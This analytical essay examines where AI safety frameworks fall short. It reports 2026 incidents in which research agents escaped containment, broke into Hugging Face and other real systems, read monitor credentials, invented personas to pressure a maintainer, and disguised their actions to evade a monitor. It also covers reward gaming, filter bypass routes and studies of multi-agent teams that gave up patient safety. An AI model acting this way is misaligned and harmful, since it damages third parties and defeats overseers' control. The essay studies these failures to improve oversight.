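Frameworks place most of their checks just before release because they assume the risk begins at release. That assumption is reasonable for misuse by outsiders, who can't misuse a model that only its developer can reach. It is wrong if a model can do harm by itself while the company is still training, testing or using it. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, and Anthropic and a British government institute soon found cases of their own.

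### What the frameworks already covered

By that summer, the main frameworks had moved some checks ahead of release. OpenAI's Critical level applied during development, and its High level in cybersecurity required safeguards before large-scale internal use. Google's rules for internal use covered only automated research and misalignment, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help hackers needed no deployment safeguards until external release. Once Anthropic judged an internal model significantly riskier, it had 30 days to write an analysis.

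None of these clauses specified how to contain a model during testing. Each applied only after the company had judged a model dangerous enough, and the company needed test results to judge that. A research model that only a few staff used could also stay below "large-scale" internal use indefinitely.

### From a note in May to a breach in July

The OpenAI incident began during the training of several research models in May and June. The company never meant to release these models, and it ran them as agents, which use software tools over many steps. One of them, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1, later drove the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a small number of staff used it.

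On 12 May an agent left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a file it lacked. Others found such notes and began to reply, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour. This behaviour could not have triggered a capability threshold, because these were training runs and nobody was measuring capability. OpenAI's framework listed this danger, undermining safeguards, among its Research Categories, but those categories have no thresholds.

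A month later, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the run. The framework gave the responders no reason to overrule that advice, because its triggers concern a model's capabilities and the alert concerned the agents' actions.

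On 5 July, responders investigating an outage of the shared service found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. A rule that suspended testing after any loss of containment until someone had both repaired the software and explained the models' behaviour would have taken effect six days before the breach.

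The agents had internet access again on 8 July. Many had tasks that may have been impossible, and they looked for other ways to pass. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

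Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's investigators learned only after a separate alert on 19 July that both companies had found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

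That alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, where agents had already gained administrator access to a research cluster. The agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

In the notation used earlier, *t*(D) is 11 July, when the harm began, and *t*(P) is 19 July, when the sign that OpenAI acted on appeared. The sign came after the harm began, so no lead time *L*, however short, satisfies *t*(P) + *L* < *t*(D). If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as the sign, it would have had two weeks before the harm began.

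OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its newer system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve how well its monitors spot this sort of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on the earlier signs. OpenAI says in the technical report that some of them "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the accompanying article that they "should have".

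Outside researchers could confirm the scale of the attack but not how OpenAI handled the warnings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test would mark them, whereas OpenAI had first said that the models were after the test's solutions. The researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation didn't cover most of the May and June activity or OpenAI's own response, so the account of the missed signs comes only from OpenAI.

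It is also debatable whether the breach itself should have set off the Critical trigger. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". That is close to the second half of its Critical definition, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI might answer that the threshold describes a single model, whereas this attack involved hundreds of agents that pooled their work and started from credentials people had left exposed online. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1, which is at least as strict as the halt that a Critical rating requires. OpenAI (2026) said in late July that it would take the incident to its Safety Advisory Group under the framework once its review was complete, so the formal process came after the decisions it was supposed to guide.

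### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

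An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises, in which a model had to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had entered a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it had left the simulation but then convinced itself that it hadn't, and software that it published ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously took this as a hopeful sign about newer models, though three unplanned cases in different exercises are too few to establish a trend.

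The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reported on 4 August that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise (*Incident Report*, 2026). Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff had noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

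AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Boeing similarly kept its rating of MCAS after the system had changed.

These incidents also show that the gap continues after release. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, yet versions of it with reduced safeguards were involved in both the Hugging Face breach and the AISI incident. A model can pass every check at release and later be tested without the safeguards that justified releasing it.

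### Where the monitors were pointing

Anthropic had done a good deal to monitor its models before July. In April it began a company-wide security effort that eventually involved about 150 product engineers, and it built monitoring for its staff's coding agents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the transcripts.

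Small random samples often miss rare events. Anthropic's review found six bad runs, and it found all six only because it went back through the whole set. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

Tests by outside partners were especially exposed because Anthropic relied solely on how the partner had set up the environment for protection. A simulated network with made-up targets looked harmless, so it seemed to need less monitoring than a coding agent with access to company systems. OpenAI had likewise concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. This is sensible when monitoring is expensive, but it leaves work unmonitored when its risk has been underestimated.

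Tasks that were very hard or seemed impossible may also have contributed to each of the incidents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to believe that their task had no legitimate solution, although others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable. Testers should also spell out what is off limits, keep the test offline by default and monitor each run live.

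In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments that had rewarded cheating or could have. The resulting model tried to break out of a simulated test and attack simulated outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models went as far. Another AI model simulated the outside world throughout, so the experiment is better evidence of what such training can teach a model than of how often this would happen in practice.

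If cheating in training leads to break-outs later, it could serve as an earlier sign than any capability score. OpenAI later found that Internal Model 1's predecessors in training had probed their surroundings more and more as one run went on. Anthropic has acted on signs like this without being prompted by a capability threshold. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing the model game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. OpenAI is now setting thresholds for intervening in training, but it will have to decide what counts as cheating, since users sometimes want an unexpected shortcut.

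### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI was still investigating the breach on 7 August when it announced that Astra, a model that had played no part in it, might have Critical cyber capability. It is unclear whether the breach or Astra's possible capability led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said the pause followed the breach and served to harden its training systems. Both events probably contributed, so the pause, the first of its kind at OpenAI, is weak evidence that the Critical trigger would have stopped training by itself.

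The new monitoring covers all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. Detectors that need little compute check the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. An overhead this large will tempt any company to exempt work that seems safe.

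After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. A response within an hour would also have been fast enough to interrupt a break-in that spread over 13 hours. But the rule still applies only above a set capability level, and a company may not know a new model's level until it has run the tests.

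On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It released Astra 16 days later, which was 27 days after the first warning about the model.

OpenAI based its case for the release on separate evidence about misuse and about the model's own conduct. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the rest. OpenAI also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into traps by including off-limits systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is the desired behaviour, but a model that recognised the trap would have produced the same result. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group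 of testers. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### Models that nobody plans to release

Anthropic's Model 2 is for internal use only, so a trigger tied to release will never apply to it, however many staff rely on it. Apart from a short review before wide use, the quickest check in Anthropic's policy is the analysis due within 30 days. At OpenAI, only 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that exposed them. The analysis can inform later decisions about a model like Model 2, but it could easily arrive after a similar incident was over.

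An unreleased model also never builds up a public record. METR's confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk rested partly on such a record, and nobody will ever have that evidence about Model 2. Meanwhile, the company's own agents may be working on its code, security and next models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls autonomous AI research one of the most consequential ways a developer can use its internal models.

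On the other hand, a company can record everything an internal model does and switch it off without consulting customers. According to the commentary *What happened*, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily suspended access to another internal model after catching it getting round internal controls and, in one case, disguising its actions to evade a monitor. OpenAI reported this the day before its part in the Hugging Face breach became public.

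A different approach is to assess the company instead of the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was a pilot of this kind. It examined the risk from misaligned agents in internal use at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so it did not matter whether or when a model would be released. The assessment took place in February and March, too early to catch the message board that OpenAI's agents started on 12 May, a week before METR published. An assessor permanently based inside the company might have seen the early signs, provided its access extended to training runs.

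### Is a test "research" under EU law?

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By late August, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the AI Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Experts disagree about how far the Act applies to the tests themselves.

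Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI could argue that at least the first exclusion covers Internal Model 1, an unreleased prototype under test. According to The Next Web, the duty to report serious incidents begins only once a model is on the market, so it did not apply to the model that did most of the damage, which was never placed on the market.

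Apollo Research, writing before the incidents, read the exemptions narrowly. It argued that a company puts an AI system into service when its own staff start using it, and that research aimed at improving a product is not purely scientific. However, the Act mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. Apollo answers that a company normally builds a model into a system before staff use it, and that the Act then treats the model as being on the market. This argument could bring Model 2 under the Act if staff in Europe use the model. It is much less applicable to a test like ExploitGym, because Apollo agrees that testing before any deployment falls outside the law.

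Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that a company loses the exemption once it loses control of its test. In a comment quoted by MLex (2026), he said the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent begins operating in the real world. Article 2(8) partly supports him because it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But that provision is meant for planned trials, and OpenAI's agents got out by accident. Regulators may have a simpler route through GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part in the breach. If it was already on the European market in July, the reporting duty could apply to it.

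American law has a similar gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the state found that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. In Congress, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of certain serious events, including a loss of control, only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It leaves open whether an attack that starts in a test and ends on another company's servers counts as outside testing.

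## What if people reach a model by a route that the policy does not count as release?

Filters, identity checks and usage monitoring are parts of the product through which customers use a model, so they may not apply to someone who reaches the model another way. A company that responds to a dangerous capability with filters assumes that everyone who uses that capability will do so through a product that has them.

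Anthropic had recognised that its models might be dangerous and had switched on the safeguard its policy called for. Yet for eleven months, tens of thousands of people had access to its models with the biological-weapons filters off.

### The human feedback platforms

AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and they use those judgements in training. Outside vendors supply many of these workers, and Anthropic gives them access through what it calls human feedback platforms.

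When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began using blocking classifiers, AI systems that read conversations as they happen and stop any that turn to biological weapons. The Next Web reported that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, these classifiers did not run on the human feedback platforms until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people had access through the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model, as a customer can.

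A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers flagged, so no warning could reach anyone. Many vendors did not screen their workers well enough to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. The company concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served good or harmful ends, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the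 gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is good evidence about the 62 transcripts but weaker evidence about the 378. If 30 random transcripts show no misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could still contain it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Misuse would also be hardest to recognise among the 378, because a person paid to ask for dangerous information looks much the same whatever the motive.

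In a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blogger thezvi writes that the argument from short conversations assumes that useful help with a biological weapon takes repeated use over weeks. The blogger doubts this, because someone may be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve. Anthropic's own case for keeping customers' data for 30 days also weakens the argument. The company wants the data because steps towards a weapon can look harmless one request at a time. A worker could have spread a project over many short conversations, and a search that judged each transcript separately might have missed it. Serious misuse still seems improbable, mainly because very few people want to build such a weapon.

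In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a rating of "very low" for the risk from known weapons. It has since revised the February rating to "low". Anthropic admits that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

### Which routes the policy named

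This was arguably more than an ordinary software fault, because the controls meant to replace the filter for people with special access were also weak or missing. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, systems open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring. In plans from the same month, Anthropic described its own vetting of partners as the control that would make up for any change to the standard safeguards. But on the human feedback platforms, the vendors did the vetting, and the classifiers' warnings were not recorded.

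But a fault in one setting does not explain why it lasted eleven months. During that period, Anthropic wrote a long assessment of its weapons risk but did not look at the platforms, because they were not on its list of places where an attacker might reach a model. Similarly, in British pandemic planning, nobody was responsible for the scenario missing from the planners' register.

Anthropic's current policy still covers few routes to a model. For both weapons thresholds, it recommends that a developer show that attackers will gain little "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights", which arguably leaves out a platform for paid raters. The policy mentions contractors and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the products only in its recommendations for the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic says its models have not reached. Google and OpenAI tie their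 safeguards against biological misuse to external release, so it is unclear how either would treat access by a vendor's 50,000 workers.

Companies also put most of their testing effort into whether a filter can withstand an attack. Anthropic plans to test this through red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and intelligence on jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model or its filters into giving a forbidden answer. None of these would necessarily reveal that the filter is switched off somewhere. thezvi writes that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them rather than tricked them.

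Several other groups have access to models with fewer protections than the ones customers use. Anthropic acknowledges that some outside testers use unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Staff are another such group. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use was not monitored and who gave an agent an open-ended task among very sensitive computing resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of these agents only because of the deletion. It believes that the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

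Some trusted customers are exempt from the biology filters, and an outsider might hijack one of their agents by planting instructions in something it reads. Anthropic thinks this is extremely unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Its most interesting argument is that anyone who could hijack agents reliably would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody is known to have managed that. This is decent evidence against a large scheme, but weaker evidence against a person who needs only one exempt agent.

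Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards as of mid-August. Rivals may have no such gaps, or they may not have looked.

### A contractor's access to Mythos

The August report described a second failure, in which a few contractors who labelled data for Anthropic obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

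That same month, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and a source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the group was in a Discord chat. The month, model and vendor connection match those in the Risk Report, so this is probably the same incident.

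The main safeguard for Mythos Preview was the restriction on who could use it. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because of its hacking skill and was using the delay to help secure important software through Project Glasswing. If Bloomberg's account is right, the restriction failed on its first day. But Anthropic could end the unauthorized access quickly once it knew, because the model still ran on systems Anthropic controlled.

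### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it on other hardware, without the company's filters, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The company may not notice, since the original is still in place. It cannot switch off the copy, so only protection that works before the theft is useful.

All three main frameworks therefore call for security around the weights, but how much protection these commitments give depends on whom the security is meant to keep out.

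Anthropic's ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown methods of attack. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those. It lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The public version of the report omits caveats on six of the ten. This secrecy is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how good the controls are.

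Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders in May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 protections. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. It reasoned that the known-weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely usable jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. This reasoning is persuasive if the thief keeps the weights, but if the thief posts them online, a single theft gives large numbers of people an unguarded model.

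The novel-weapons threshold concerns well-funded teams, some of which could be state-backed. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale. That level is meant to withstand most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. Anthropic has determined that its current models do not meet the threshold, but thezvi still objects that the company guards Model 2, its most capable internal model, with only ASL-3 security.

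Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. It is adding computing from more providers, whose security varies. Capable models help attackers faster than defenders can adapt. And as a company checks its customers more carefully and makes its models harder to copy, other ways of using a model without safeguards take more effort, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

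### Training a rival on a model's answers

A developer can also obtain much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic calls this a distillation attack when someone does it systematically and without permission, bypassing controls such as limits on which countries may use its models. In its August report, Anthropic counted an attack as successful if the attacker collected about 10,000 or more transcripts and these led to a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. By that measure, a few people with unmonitored access could do a lot of harm. thezvi considered distillation by far the most worrying possible use of the contractors' credential.

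Filters and account checks can interrupt the collection of answers, but they do not affect the new model once it exists. That model may have some of the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards, and its developer may have no safety framework.

Anthropic's first policy included protection against distillation in its ASL-2 security standard, the level below ASL-3. The company removed it in October 2024, saying that models stored under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful capability thresholds, though distillation was still a concern for more capable models. This was reasonable for weapons risk, since a copy of a harmless model is also harmless. But Anthropic needed working defences by the time a model became dangerous, and the change removed a reason to build them early. Version 3.4 of the policy has no separate commitment on distillation.

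Since Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and for Claude Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases the notes Fable 5 writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by training models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced what the models gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. As of mid-July they protected only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get past them.

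In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

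The second view seems more likely, though anonymous remarks are thin evidence for either. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability so quickly that a follower could make up a good deal of ground without copying anyone. Better defences against distillation would hold rivals back, and so delay an unguarded equivalent, for much longer if distillation is the main reason they keep up than if it is a minor one.

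### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot monitor how people use the models or withdraw them. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. The security blogger thinks that one of them, GLM 5.3, is already as capable as Mythos 5, but gives no test results to support this.

A company's framework cannot put safeguards on another developer's model, and its triggers depend on what the company's own models can do. Meta's test of unique enablement does take other models into account, but if a dangerous model is free to download, Meta's next model is less likely to meet the test. Companies may also cite other developers' dangerous models as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

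Filters on a leading product can therefore keep a new ability from the general public only until a downloadable model catches up. If downloadable models were a full year behind in biology, they would have reached the level of Claude Opus 4 by May 2026. The lag may be longer, because overall capability is only a rough guide to capability in biology and a developer can leave sensitive material out of the training data. Even so, amateurs will probably soon be able to get this kind of help without having to get past Anthropic's filters.

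### Is it enough to slow most attackers down?

A defender of filters could accept all of this and reply that filters don't have to be perfect, because few people want to cause a catastrophe, most of those who do are not very capable, and every obstacle makes some of them give up. Similarly, for known weapons, Anthropic recommends measures that are hard to get round "reliably, sustainably", which would be enough if making a weapon really does take weeks of help.

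Filters do stop real requests. Ortutay reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic counted this among attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons, though legitimate scientists also write grant applications.

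How much a filter achieves overall depends on how many attackers meet it. If it stops a fraction *q* of those who do, and a fraction *f* of all attackers use a route without it, the share who get help is

*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose the filter stops 95% of the attackers who meet it, and 5% of all attackers find another route. Then just under 10% get help. Improving the filter to 99% brings this down to about 6%, but even a perfect filter would leave 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company that keeps improving its filter will at some point gain more by looking for unguarded routes.

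Stopping 90% of attackers might prevent most of the harm from fraud, but not from pandemic weapons, where one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Filters are also least effective against the attackers most likely to succeed, because states and well-funded groups are better able than amateurs to get around them by stealing weights or placing someone at a vendor.

In Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons, as thezvi reports them, the risk rises with the number of such groups. The company puts the chance that a given group attempts to develop one at 1–10%, that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. The overall range that thezvi quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, would fit about ten groups. If stolen or downloadable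 models brought the number to thirty, the upper figure would rise to about 1 in 17. thezvi considers several of the inputs too low.

Slowing attackers down is still worthwhile if someone uses the extra time. Anthropic used such time with Mythos Preview, when Project Glasswing began fixing software before the model's abilities became widely available. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying paths to an attack and recommend early detection and response measures to policymakers. Those measures would help however an attacker had reached a model, but they depend on governments to carry them out.

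## What if the danger comes from many systems together, or from a harm not on the list?

Companies have mostly tested one model at a time, against a short list of catastrophes. Even if every result is accurate, these tests can miss a danger that comes from a group of agents or a harm that nobody listed.

### How a group can do what its members cannot

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time. It will finish the task in about 11% of attempts, because

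0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

Three complete attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 29%. But suppose a second copy of the model checks each step and can send the work back twice. The chance of getting through a step is now 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and the chance of finishing is

0.992^10 ≈ 0.92.

The model is the same in both cases. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the checker spots every mistake and that each try is independent, but even a mediocre checker would help a lot.

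Different models can also make up for each other's limits. A strong model that refuses harmful requests may still answer harmless-looking parts of a harmful request, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse can put the parts together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which attackers combined individually safe models to carry out tasks that neither could do reliably alone.

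Lasting memory has a similar effect. An agent that keeps notes can learn from its failures over months, and a test that starts it with no notes will miss this. Before the Hugging Face breach, the message board gave OpenAI's agents a shared memory that the company had not intended.

Groups of AI agents can now be very large. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent.

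### Safe alone, less safe in a team

A team of AI agents can be more dangerous than its members even if it is no more capable, because agents may make different choices in a team. For each of five Claude models, Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on that model.

In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000. The two goals were incompatible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would bring the average cost to $1,445. The experiment therefore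 measured how much safety the agents would give up to save money.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. The second job was to build a news recommender that could win more views by promoting false stories. On that job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted either result from the model's behaviour when working alone.

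The most likely explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The programmers kept to the parts the manager had assigned them. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the finished sepsis program less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix it when they found that it harmed patients. Across the five models, differences in testing the program, noticing the harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

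Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. These are changes to the team, not the model, so an assessment of the model can't show whether a customer has made them.

The study covers only Claude models, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose the two programming jobs because earlier work had already found a gap there. The gaps may be smaller elsewhere. When teams wrote consulting proposals, for example, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the newer models.

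All nine agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person. In its 77 scenarios, users competed for a computing budget, clinic appointments, a say in a group order or booking, or a place in the queue to release code. In all four settings, teams with one agent per user did worse than a single agent serving everyone.

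With the computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a test that measured only the total score would have rewarded the interference.

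In the clinic, some urgent patients' details arrived over several calls. Teams of Opus 5 agents failed to book many of these patients in time, yet in 80% of those failures at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The model would have passed a test of whether it can recognise an urgent patient.

Missed appointments are not catastrophes. Clearer instructions also raised the Opus 5 teams' success in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. However, each setting needed a different fix. Letting only a lead agent complete a group order made almost no difference, but making agents read their messages first fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs. Paliskara and colleagues also note that when agents meet in a shared workspace, there may be nobody who can appoint a leader.

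Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. In the experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide their requests between two services. Groups did much better when each agent received its own random number than when all nine received the same one. With two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, so testing one agent at a time would have shown almost no difference. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar problem among agents choosing a route after the same traffic warning, and recommends testing whole populations of agents.

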